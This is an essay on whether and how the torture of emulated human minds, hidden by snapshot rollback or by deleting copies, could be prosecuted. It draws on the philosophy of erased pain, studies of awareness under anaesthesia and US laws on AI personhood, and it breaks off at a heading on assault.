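# Prosecuting abuse of emulated minds whose memories of it were erased

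## Emulated minds, snapshots and how erasure removes the witness

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of one particular brain, accurate enough to behave as the brain's owner would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method, which is to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If this ever works on a human, the result will be a person who thinks, remembers and feels pain, and who exists as data on a machine. The individual or company that controls the machine is the emulation's host.

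Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the inner workings that make the system do it. In their notation, a system's state x(t) and input I determine its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its state determines its outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if its outputs match within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report that it could not.

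On a computer, the state x(t) is a very large set of numbers, which a host can save as a snapshot. Zanichelli and colleagues put the working memory of a simplified mouse-brain model at 1 to 2 terabytes, or 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, a snapshot of a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would fill between 1.3 and 2.6 petabytes, and more if a faithful model needs finer detail. Rolling an emulation back means stopping it and restarting it from an earlier snapshot. A host can also start two runs, called branches, from one snapshot. The branches soon differ because of different inputs or random noise.

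An emulation need not run at human speed. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) measure the length of an experience in subjective time, which is clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. An emulated person running at ten times human speed lives ten hours for every hour of clock time, and the host sets the speed. Gizmodo, covering a talk by Sandberg, listed among his open problems whether an emulation would have a right to live in real time.

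Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman hold, tentatively, that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware of neurons, for instance on the way they convert information between electrical and chemical form. An emulation that left this out could talk like a person without being able to suffer. A prosecution for cruelty makes sense only if Bostrom and Shulman are right, so the cases that follow assume they are.

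### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has emulated a human being, or even a mouse. Every case of an abused emulation is hypothetical, including the one set out below.

Existing research on brain emulation concerns small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no species in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of individual neurons at once. The nearest attempts covered about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring diagrams, known as connectomes, exist only for small organisms. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

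Work on the fruit fly is further along. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons whose only adjustable number is the overall strength of a synapse. Experiments confirmed 91 per cent of its 164 tested predictions, which were mostly about feeding and grooming. The model treats neurons as silent until something excites them and omits most of the brain's chemical signalling. Two fuller maps followed in 2026. In June a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome that joins the fly's brain to its nerve cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. A map of the male fly's nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons, was published on 3 September, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

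By March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems had announced a complete fly brain emulation in a virtual body. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, pointed out that Eon's published code drew on Shiu's 2024 work and that Eon had not yet released the new part, the link from brain to body. According to a Russian news report, Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026), the developers did not claim to have transferred the fly's subjective experience.

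In *The digital sphinx* (August 2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected the wiring diagram of a worm to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid walked like a real fly. The researchers call it biologically meaningless, since a worm's nervous system is not built to move six legs, and conclude that lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a lifelike brain. That September, internet users began making virtual flies play video games, and at least one commenter worried about torturing them. The neuroscientist Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious.

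The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Maximilian Schons, who worked on the 2025 survey, gives the same range in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, though he once thought the idea absurd. A 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain allowed up to 17 years and at least $7 billion for proofreading alone. Schons now sees a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million, but this would still only map a mouse brain, not emulate a human one.

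### Three kinds of erasure

Chomanski describes emulations as exceptionally vulnerable, using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another when it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. A small child is in this position for some years, but an emulated adult could be in it permanently, because the host supplies its processor, surroundings and continuity of memory. Of these, memory is the one that matters to a court, and a host could remove it in several ways.

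Rollback is the crudest and most thorough way to erase a memory. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the state at restart is the state at the moment of the snapshot. Behaviour is a function of the state, so even a skilled interviewer could not draw out anything about the missing period unless the victim had learned of it again from outside. She could still describe everything up to the snapshot, such as a threat or a demand she had refused. She might also notice that the clock had jumped, provided the host let her see an accurate one. The jump would prove little, because a rollback that hides torture feels the same from the inside as a pause for maintenance. Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, imagined an emulation who dies in an accident and is restored from a backup without the latest memories, and a host might use the same procedure after any hardware failure.

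Editing removes or rewrites particular memories and leaves the rest intact. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg warned that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states. Editing may be much harder than rollback, however. Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis was that engineers could build an emulation from low-level detail without understanding how the whole produces thought. A host in that position could copy a person perfectly without knowing which of her synapses stored a particular memory. A clumsy edit might leave her with a dread of one employee's voice, or a firm conclusion she could not remember the reason for. She could report those oddities, along with everything she lived through before and after the erased events. How much more she could say would depend on the editor's skill.

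Deleting a separate copy removes the witness without altering the survivor's memory. The host starts a second run from a snapshot, abuses it, and destroys it, so the person who suffered no longer exists to report the abuse. The survivor knows what the deleted copy knew when they separated, but nothing that happened to it later. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that copies would make obvious witnesses in a trial because they hold privileged information about one another, but this is true only of their shared past.

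### The case of Mara

Mara is an emulation who runs at ten times human speed. At 09:00 her host saves a snapshot of her. It then inflicts severe pain on her for four hours by the clock to force her to obey. For Mara this lasts 40 hours. At 13:00 the host restores the 09:00 snapshot and deletes the later state.

The Mara who resumes work at 13:00 has not refused or conceded anything. The host had to copy whatever it gained from her compliance, perhaps a password or a finished piece of work, off the machine before the rollback. If she checks the time, she will find four hours missing, and any colleagues who run at her speed will have lived 40 hours without her. Her host can tell her that it was moving her to a new server. It could also have shortened the gap by running her faster. At a thousand times human speed, if the hardware allowed it, 40 subjective hours would take less than two and a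 half minutes.

In the variant, the host leaves Mara alone and uses the snapshot to start a second copy at 09:00. It torments the copy for the same 40 subjective hours and deletes it at 13:00. Mara works through the morning as usual. Her memories have no gap, her clock is right, and her colleagues saw her the whole time. If an investigator asked whether anything unusual had happened that day, she would honestly answer no.

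### Where an ordinary prosecution fails

Police usually learn of an assault because somebody reports it. After the rollback, Mara can report only a gap that has an innocent explanation, and in the variant she has no gap at all. Bostrom and Shulman warned that a host could mistreat digital minds "invisibly" inside a computer, and they proposed something like child protective services. The comparison fits the complaint stage well, since infants cannot report crimes either, but it is weaker at later stages because a doctor can find an infant's injuries and an older child may eventually talk.

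Erasure also limits Mara's testimony, because courts generally confine an ordinary witness to what she perceived for herself. Mara can speak about her relations with the host before 09:00, which may help to prove a motive. She cannot say whether anyone hurt her, for how long, or what they wanted. Starting another copy from the snapshot would add a second witness who knows no more than she does.

A doctor who examines a human victim looks for traces of the violence. After the rollback, every number that makes up Mara is the same as it was at 09:00. An expert who compared her with the stored snapshot at the moment of restart would find a perfect match, just as if the host had only paused her. In the variant, an examination would find a morning of ordinary work. Any trace that survives must lie outside her mind, in the machines, the accounts or the memories of employees.

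The prosecution has to identify both the person who gave the order and the mind that suffered. Mara may know everyone who could have given the order, but she cannot tell who did. In the variant, the host can also deny that a second copy ever ran. If investigators prove that some program was running, the host can call it a crude simulation that printed cries of pain. A recording of those cries would not settle the matter, because convincing behaviour can come from a system with the wrong internal workings, as the walking hybrid of worm and fly shows. To rebut the defence, the prosecutor would need evidence of what the program was, but the host deleted the program.

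A prosecutor who takes Mara's case has to answer the following questions in order, because failing to answer an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. Is it a wrong to inflict pain that the victim will never remember and that leaves no lasting injury?
2. Who was the victim? It might be the Mara who is alive now, or the branch that lived from 09:00 to 13:00 and then ended. Which existing crime, if any, covers what the host did to her?
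3. What evidence outside her memory shows that an emulation was running during those four hours, and that somebody deliberately caused it pain?
4. Can a court convict on that evidence when the victim can neither confirm nor deny the charge?
5. If the evidence falls short because the host destroyed it, can the court punish the destruction itself, or hold it against the host?
6. Did the law require the host to keep records and admit inspectors before anyone suspected a crime, and could the host have run Mara's copy where neither would have found it?

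## Whether suffering that was later erased is still a wrong

Mara's host could admit everything it did between 09:00 and 13:00 and still deny that it wronged her. She went back to work with the memories, skills and health she had at 09:00, and she will never have a nightmare about that morning. The host might argue that a court has nothing to punish if she is no worse off.

This defence treats harming a person and wronging her as the same thing, but philosophers of law usually distinguish them. Harming her means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, while wronging her means breaking a duty owed to her. Someone who reads a stranger's diary and puts it back unnoticed wrongs the stranger without harming her. The four main views of erased suffering differ over whether the host harmed anyone, whether it wronged anyone, and whether that person was Mara.

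### Four views of the erased hours

On the felt-pain view, pain is bad while somebody feels it, whatever happens afterwards. A patient asked the website AskPhilosophers about a colonoscopy during which an observer could see that the patient was in extreme pain, although the anaesthetic left the patient with no memory of it. Amy Kind replied that experienced pain still counts as pain if nobody remembers it, though she added that colonoscopy patients usually receive a painkiller too (Kind and Rapaport 2011). A memory of torture is a further evil, but it is terrible largely because the torture itself was terrible. If the felt-pain view is right, the host harmed its victim for 40 subjective hours, and the harm grew with each hour.

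On the trace view, only what leaves a mark on a person's later life can harm her. The best argument for it compares Mara at 13:00 with the Mara who would have existed if the host had paused her for four hours. Their internal states are identical, so given the same surroundings they will have the same moods, abilities and prospects. Someone who thinks felt pain counts in itself would add up Mara's wellbeing over every subjective moment she lived, including 40 hours when it was far below zero. On the trace view, the sum starts at 13:00 and is the same for both Maras. Some doctors reason this way. In *Iatrogenic Torture* (2008), Marks describes discussing sedation with his doctor before minor surgery. The doctor conceded that sedated patients sometimes cry out, then assured him that "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen".

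The rights view starts from cases with no suffering. In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), John Gardner and Stephen Shute imagined a man who rapes an unconscious woman without injuring her, and neither she nor anyone else ever finds out. They argued that he still wronged her gravely, because he used a person as a mere thing. Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) gave the milder example of a stranger who naps in your bed while you are out and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing, but he used your bed without your permission. On this view the wrong is complete when the act is done, so a later rollback cannot undo it. Mara's host used her mind as an instrument for extracting obedience, which would have wronged her even if the method had been painless.

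Ripstein's example leaves the host one possible defence. The homeowner owns the bed, but the host owns the processor, so it may argue that it was only using its own property. The prosecution would have to reply that owning the machine does not include owning the person who runs on it. A court can accept that reply only if the law already treats emulations as persons or the court is willing to recognise them as persons itself.

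On the separate-subject view, somebody suffered, but not the Mara who is alive now. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described taking sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but removed all memory of the second half. He called that half-hour a "psychological branch-line", because the person living through it is linked by memory to his past but not to his future. If he solved a practical problem during the half-hour, he had to write himself a letter about it, and he once found one underneath his razor. Parfit concluded that his relation to himself the next day was in some respects like a relation to another person.

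Mara's 40 hours fit this description closely. The sufferer remembered Mara's whole life up to 09:00, and nobody after 13:00 has the sufferer's memories of those hours. The separate-subject view is even more natural in the variant where the host torments a second copy while Mara works. In a related case of Parfit's, a machine copies a man to Mars without destroying the original. When the original pinches himself, the copy feels nothing.

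### Torture that ends in death

Death ends memory as thoroughly as a rollback does. Suppose a murderer tortures one prisoner for a week, keeps another in a coma for a week, and then kills both. Almost everyone would say that the tortured man had the worse week and that the murderer did something worse to him. The trace view cannot easily explain this, because neither man has a later life that his treatment could affect.

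Marks put a version of this argument to his doctor. If forgotten pain never happened, he said, then no pain in life matters, since the dead presumably remember none of it. The doctor answered that, strictly speaking, the dead do not fail to remember, because only the living can remember or fail to remember. Marks was delighted by the answer but still declined the sedative.

The doctor's answer is about the word "remember", but a defender of the trace view could use it to develop a better reply. Perhaps pain harms a survivor only through the traces it leaves, while someone who dies has to be judged by his last days because no later ones follow. This gives the right answer for the two prisoners, but it has a strange result for emulations. Suppose the host torments Mara for 40 hours and then deletes her, believing that no snapshot exists. On the amended view, it has done her a terrible harm.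 But if an engineer finds a backup made before the torture and starts it a year later, the same view implies that the torture has become harmless. Restoring Mara is good for her and her friends, but it is hard to see how it could change what those 40 hours were like.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, used death to make the same point about the future. A man who knows he is about to die learns that his death will be painful. He has reason to be concerned, though he will never remember the pain.

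None of this counts against the separate-subject view. The person who lived from 09:00 to 13:00 was in much the same position as the tortured prisoner, since she suffered and then her life, or that stretch of it, ended. Whether ending it was also a killing is a different question.

### A hundred years and a perfect reset

Four hours may seem too short to matter, so philosophers and internet commenters often lengthen the example. Suppose the torment lasts a hundred subjective years, after which the victim returns to exactly her earlier condition. At Mara's usual speed, this would take ten years of clock time. To fit it between 09:00 and 13:00, the host would have to run her about 219,000 times faster than a human.

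If harm requires a trace, neither a second of agony nor a century of it is a harm when a perfect reset follows, because neither leaves anything behind. The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* opens with a similar kidnapping, in which attackers scan a man's brain, torture him, and restore him as though nothing had happened. The poster assumes this is bad and finds the puzzle in harder cases, where a computer merely replays a recording.

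A defender of the trace view has three replies, the first of which is that resets are never perfect. Pain can leave a habit of tension or a vague dread even in somebody who cannot say where it came from, and *General Anesthesia*, a review of consciousness research, allows that patients may form implicit memories of events they cannot recall. This is a fair point about brains, and it may explain some of our horror at the example, but it does not apply to Mara, whose rollback was exact.

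The defender may also point to the lost time. A human victim would return to find that a hundred years had passed and her friends had died, which is a large trace. But a fast host can reduce the loss to four hours, or to minutes, without reducing the agony, and in the variant Mara loses no time.

The defender's remaining reply is to accept the conclusion and say that if nothing in the victim's later life could reveal whether the torture happened, it does not matter whether it did. This confuses what can be found out afterwards with what happened. The same reasoning would also imply that if humanity died out and nobody ever found its remains, no life in history would matter, including those being lived now.

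The hundred-year case also counts somewhat against the separate-subject view. After ten minutes of pain, the person on the branch is plainly still Mara in character and outlook, but after a century she might have little in common with the woman who was working at 09:00, and it would be easier to call her somebody else. Yet the torment does not seem to become a wrong only once she counts as somebody else. Deciding who she was may settle who the indictment names as the victim, but it has little bearing on whether there should be an indictment.

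### Money for pain already past

Kind tested the trace view with a hypothetical deal in which you receive $10,000 for undergoing an hour of extreme agony, after which the torturer gives you a drug that makes you forget it. She then varied the terms, raising the payment to $1 million or the torture to six hours or three weeks. If erased pain didn't matter, you should accept the hour of agony for a single dollar. Most people would want far more, and many would refuse altogether. Some would accept, but those who demand a large payment still think the experience is bad for them.

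In another version of the case, any agony comes before the offer. A stranger who is almost never wrong about people's choices offers Mara a fortune and tells her that he predicted her answer this morning. If he predicted that she would accept, he put her through a hundred years of agony and then rolled her back. Otherwise, he left her alone. (A host could make such predictions accurately by running a copy of her first.) Many people who would reject Kind's deal are tempted to take this money. They reason that they can't change what has already happened, so their choice only determines whether they leave with the fortune.

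Parfit's discussion of attitudes to time suggests a way to explain this without concluding that erased pain does not matter. In his example, "My Past or Future Operations", a hospital performs a safe but very painful operation without anaesthetic, because the patient has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards a drug removes the patient's memory of the last few hours. Parfit imagines waking up with no idea whether he has had his operation. His nurse knows that he is one of two patients but cannot remember which. One suffered for ten hours yesterday, and the other will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit hopes he is the first patient, and he thinks most of us would too, although this means a life with nine more hours of pain.

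Parfit explained that he put amnesia in the story so that the main difference between the patient's past and future pain would be when it happened. We can only believe that future pain will happen and imagine it, and without his memories the patient can only believe in and imagine his past pain too. Parfit suspected that readers would distrust the amnesia, so he added a second case in which the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and it is over, or he had two hours and has one more to come. The patient still prefers to have had the five hours.

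The second case matters most for Mara. People discount past pain even when they remember it, so their willingness to take the stranger's money is not evidence that erasure makes pain harmless. Parfit called this attitude the bias towards the future. He rejected the idea that we have it only because we cannot change the past. A prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon cannot change that either, but he does not view it as he would if it were over. Parfit (1995) later told an interviewer that the bias towards the future, unlike a preference for putting pain off, depends on facts that involve metaphysics.

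Later philosophers have argued over whether the bias is rational. Tom Dougherty's *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (2011) argues that someone who has the bias and dislikes risk can be led through a series of choices that each look sensible but together leave her with more pain and no compensating benefit. That is a reason to distrust the bias as a guide to how bad a pain was, though she could also avoid this result by giving up her dislike of risk instead.

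A judge also differs from Parfit's patient because the pain is someone else's. Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of agony. The next day he learns that she has already suffered those months and died. This hardly comforts him. Philosophers long assumed that people are neutral about time in this way whenever the pain belongs to others, but Greene, Latham and colleagues did not find consistent neutrality when they tested the assumption in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021). Jurors may therefore be inclined to feel that Mara's ordeal matters less because it is over. But every assault that reaches a court is in the past, so a court that discounted pain for being past would have to discount it for every victim.

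Suppose the host tells Mara its plan at 08:59. On the strongest form of the separate-subject view, she could reply that the coming pain belongs to somebody else. Parfit reported that some writers allow a version of this claim for what he called a double dose of amnesia, in which the sufferer has no memories of her earlier life during the pain and no memories of the pain afterwards. He thought the claim controversial and noted that it would not cover his hospital patient, who keeps all his memories during the operation. It would not cover Mara either. In another of Parfit's cases, presented in a University of Notre Dame lecture, a callous neurosurgeon will operate on a conscious prisoner and, while he is in pain, switch off his memories of his life so far. It is hard to believe that the prisoner should stop dreading the operation once he learns this. If he should still dread it, then losing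 one's memories is not enough to make one's future pain somebody else's.

### Patients who respond and do not remember

The arguments so far rest on reactions to imaginary cases. Rapaport mentioned another in answering the colonoscopy patient, one that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in 1978. It involves a fictional drug, an "amnestic", which leaves a patient able to feel pain but unable to show or remember it. Some combinations of real drugs have nearly the same effects.

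During many operations, doctors give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who became conscious could not signal it. In the isolated-forearm technique, staff inflate a cuff around one arm before giving the drug, to keep it out of the forearm so that the hand can still move. They then ask the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze again if in pain. Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues used the technique on 260 adults at six sites just after doctors had inserted a breathing tube (*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, 2017). A later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 found a higher rate of response, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

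Studies of sedation for short procedures give weaker evidence but larger numbers. *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department* (Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) covers 103 patients at a Danish hospital, most of whom needed a dislocated joint put back or a broken bone straightened. They received remimazolam, a fast-acting benzodiazepine sedative that also blocks the formation of memories. Staff looked for moaning, grimacing and waking up, and questioned patients ten minutes after they woke. *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* (Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues, 2026) examines a briefer pain, the burning that the anaesthetic propofol can cause as it enters a vein.

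| Study | Patients | Response at the time | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues | 260 | 12 (4.6%) squeezed on command; 5 of the 12 signalled pain | None of the 253 questioned recalled anything from the operation |
| University of Sydney | 338 | 11% squeezed on command; about half of these signalled pain | None recalled the commands; one recalled the surgery |
| Andreassen and colleagues | 103 | 41% showed signs of pain | All but two recalled no pain |
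| Bellouni and colleagues | 1,043 | 65% reacted to the injection | 9.8% recalled pain, typically rating it 7 out of 10 |

Response rates depend heavily on when and how often researchers ask. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 forearm studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8 per cent) responded at some point while being anaesthetised or during the operation. Sanders and colleagues measured responses at a single stage and called their own figure a conservative estimate.

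The forearm results are the nearest medical parallel to Mara's morning. A patient understands a question, reports pain by an agreed signal, and later has no memory of doing so. The 338-patient study also included nonsense statements as a check. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and only four did the reverse. This suggests that the squeezes were more than random twitches, though the numbers were small and the result only just reached statistical significance.

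Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, urges caution about such movements and declines to treat them as proof of consciousness. Patients tested with the isolated forearm technique squeeze when asked but rarely move on their own, even during surgery, and they show little or no later distress. A grimace is weaker evidence of consciousness than a squeeze on request. Bellouni and colleagues suggest that many reactions to the injection were reflexes in patients who lost consciousness too quickly to form a memory. Some of the forgotten pain in these studies may therefore never have been felt. It is harder to explain the patients who squeezed a second time, on request, to report pain, but the 2017 study had only five of them.

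Doctors disagree about how much pain matters if the patient forgets it, and their disagreement follows the philosophical one quite closely. In the Danish study, staff rated every procedure a success for everyone involved, even when they had seen signs of pain. Bellouni and colleagues suggest that remembered pain may matter more to patients than the pain of the injection itself, and ask whether hospitals need to prevent all injection pain. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* (Guo, Cheng and Yi, 2026) argues the opposite. Benzodiazepines do not relieve pain, so a patient can have a distressing experience and be unable to recall or report it. The depth of anaesthesia determines whether the patient has an experience at all, while a drug that only blocks memory acts at a later step. Guo and colleagues want anaesthetists to prevent the experience rather than rely on amnesia.

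Even a doctor who relies on amnesia is very different from Mara's host. The patient normally agreed to the procedure and benefits from it, and nobody hurts her to make her obey. But the studies are evidence that ordinary people can feel something and later not remember it, which a jury might otherwise regard as science fiction. They also bear on the separate-subject view, because when a patient signals pain during surgery and remembers nothing afterwards, neither her doctors nor her family would usually say that somebody else had been in pain.

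### What the law could punish

The felt-pain view supports criminal liability most directly. It also lets a court measure the gravity of the crime by how intense the pain was and how long it lasted in subjective time, so Mara's ordeal would count as 40 hours rather than four. The rights view supports liability too, and would do so even if the host had used Mara without hurting her. But the host violated her rights by using her, whether for 40 minutes or 40 hours, so a sentencing judge would still need to know how much she suffered. On the separate-subject view, the victim was someone other than Mara, but the case for punishment still holds because tormenting a stranger is as criminal as tormenting Mara.

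Only the trace view points towards acquittal, and even then acquittal is not certain. The host could not be sure at the time that the reset would work, because the snapshot might have been corrupt or a power failure might have left Mara with the full memory of the torment. Someone who thinks suffering does harm only through the traces it leaves can therefore still want to punish the host for taking that risk, much as the law can punish a dangerous driver who hits nobody. The penalty would be lighter, and it would shrink as hosts became better at rollback, with the awkward result that the most practised torturers would receive the lightest sentences. Given how badly the trace view handles death and the hundred-year case, a legislature would have little reason to adopt it.

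Erasure does lessen the lasting harm. If two hosts inflict the same 40 hours and only one rolls its victim back, the other victim may have years of fear ahead of her. A judge could reasonably take the missing after-effects into account, as when an assault leaves no lasting injury, but the 40 hours themselves are the same in both cases. The rollback also makes it harder for Mara to protect herself, because she cannot complain about abuse she doesn't remember, warn a colleague or ask to move to another host. The host could repeat the torment every morning, and each time Mara would experience it as if for the first time.

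Erasing the memories is arguably a second wrong. Trakas, in *Ethics and Memory*, surveys writers who defend a right to freedom of memory, under which people may keep, dampen or alter their own memories and everyone else has a duty not to interfere. These writers hold that any unwanted erasure should be a criminal offence. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, defend a more limited freedom to change one's own memories, provided, for example, that doing so does not harm others and that one has no duty to retain the memory.

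Consent would therefore distinguish two technically identical rollbacks. If rescuers reached Mara at 13:00 and she begged them to remove the memory, they would not wrong her by restoring the 09:00 snapshot, provided she understood what she was asking for. Mara's host restored the same snapshot without asking her, to hide what it had done. A medical case falls between these two. Trakas notes a debate over whether doctors who discover that a patient is awake during surgery may give her an amnesic drug without her consent. Unlike Mara's host, the doctors would be trying to spare her, but they would still be deciding for her what she may know about her own life.

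Agreement given in advance is less simple. Suppose that at 08:59 Mara had accepted an offer like Kind's, including the pain and the erasure. Ten subjective hours later she might want to withdraw, and the host could not fairly hold her to a decision made before she knew what the pain was like. Knowing that a rollback was coming might also make her ordeal worse, because she would expect the money to go to someone who remembered none of it, and she might feel that she was about to disappear.

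In the variant, a charge of unwanted erasure would fail for the surviving Mara, because the host never altered her memory. The host copied her, presumably without permission, and did everything else to the copy.

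## Who the victim is and which crimes were committed

An indictment for assault or murder must name a victim whom the law recognises as a person. Legislators wrote existing criminal codes for human beings with bodies, and no court has had to decide whether an emulation counts as a person. If Mara is legally just a program, her host did only what a company may do to its own software.

Even a sympathetic judge might be unable to extend existing criminal law to emulations. In *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970), the Supreme Court of California considered the case of a man who had attacked a pregnant woman and killed the fetus. State law defined murder as the killing of a human being. The court held that the legislators had meant somebody born alive, and that judges could not widen the definition and then apply it to an earlier act. The legislature responded the same year by adding "or a fetus"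 to the murder statute. Mara's prosecutor would probably face the same objection. A legislature could likewise respond by adding emulations to the list of possible victims, without deciding whether they may vote or own property.

### Proposals for the legal status of an emulation

*The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) describes three legal positions an uploaded mind might have, and each would lead to different charges. If the upload is property, its owner can pause, rewind or erase it freely. JURIST (2021) found this arrangement in the television series *Upload*, where a company sells simulated minds to their living relatives and can extinguish a mind when the relatives stop paying. If Mara were property, a prosecutor could charge damage to property at most. Even that charge would fail if the host owned her, or if the rollback returned her to her real owner in perfect condition.

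Muzyka's second position gives an upload some rights without making it a person. He compared it to livestock. The law would ban harmful alterations and set conditions for disposal, and this would support a charge of cruelty. The third position treats the upload as a human person, so any offence against the person could be charged. Muzyka argues that a prosthetic arm counts as part of its wearer's body, so a prosthetic brain should too.

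Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination also points to the third position. It holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. A companion principle says the same about beings that differ only in how they came into existence, which would protect a copy started from a snapshot that morning. Both principles are moral rather than legal, and they leave room for different treatment. Bostrom and Shulman allow, for example, that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Restricting the copies' votes for this reason would not justify letting anyone torture them.

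Legal theorists have two main accounts of what a person is. On the orthodox theory, as explained in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, which is why companies and ships can qualify. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate entitlements and liabilities. The bundle theory suits Mara's prosecutor better, because the case requires only one of these entitlements, protection against violence. Corporate personhood would be of little use, since it exists mainly so that a business can own things and go to court. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) calls this kind "fictional" and contrasts it with the personhood of beings who have fundamental rights. According to the paper, there is a growing consensus that the reasons for considering AI personhood at all are reasons for the kind that comes with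 fundamental rights.

### Would US laws against AI personhood cover her?

Muzyka's *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2014) names emulated humans separately from AI, which American legislators have not done. At least nine states have passed or considered laws denying personhood, consciousness or moral status to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Their sponsors had other concerns, such as the machines appointed as chief executives and chatbots standing for election mentioned in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). But courts start from the wording of a statute, and some of the wording in these laws and bills covers Mara.

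Tennessee's wording is the plainest. According to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy, a law enacted in April 2026 excludes artificial intelligence, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person". An emulation is a program running on hardware, so the law would exclude Mara however human her mind is.

Utah's law is more open to argument. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts and other bodies from recognising personhood in artificial intelligence or an inanimate object. It defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens* but does not define artificial intelligence. The prosecutor could argue that Mara's intelligence is not artificial, because nobody designed it and a scanner copied it from a woman's brain. The host would reply that a computer is an inanimate object and that Mara has no cells and belongs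 to no species. The host's reading is probably closer to what the legislators intended, since Liebman quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". Much the same argument would arise under the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), which has a shorter list of things denied personhood but also includes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects. Liebman points out that North Dakota, which is often grouped with these two states, removed the prohibition from its bill before passing it.

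The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June 2026, would do more damage to a prosecution. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. Mara would meet this definition because every emulation is also a simulation on Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, though her lawyers might argue that she is only an emulation. The bill then declares all such systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* contains a similar declaration.

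Denying sentience is worse for Mara than denying personhood. Utah's list of non-persons includes nonhuman animals, and cruelty to animals is still a crime there. Utah's legislature could likewise make it a crime to torment an emulation without calling her a person. Under Ohio's proposed law, a prosecutor could not prove that Mara felt pain, because the law would already have declared her nonsentient. A later legislature could make an exception if it noticed the problem, but none of the laws and bills that the Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

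### Cruelty without personhood or testimony

Animal-cruelty law allows a state to punish someone for inflicting pain on a victim that is not a person and cannot give evidence. Under section 4 of the United Kingdom's Animal Welfare Act 2006, a prosecutor must show that the defendant's act caused an animal to suffer, that the defendant knew or should have known that it would, and that the suffering was unnecessary. Vets and other witnesses supply the evidence. The offence does not depend on whether the animal remembers the suffering or has recovered from it.

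The Act as it stands would not protect Mara, because it defines an animal as a vertebrate other than man, but legislators could borrow its structure. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Applied to law, the principle would give an emulated mouse the same protection as a biological mouse. The same reasoning would give an emulated human much more protection than a mouse, so a cruelty offence would be a minimum for Mara.

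Section 4 also does not apply to destroying an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner", so a host could delete a copy painlessly without committing the offence. Cruelty law also lets people own animals and put them to work, and the only test is whether the suffering served a legitimate purpose. A host might claim that it was testing Mara's resistance to pressure, an excuse no court would accept for torturing a human employee.

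### Assault

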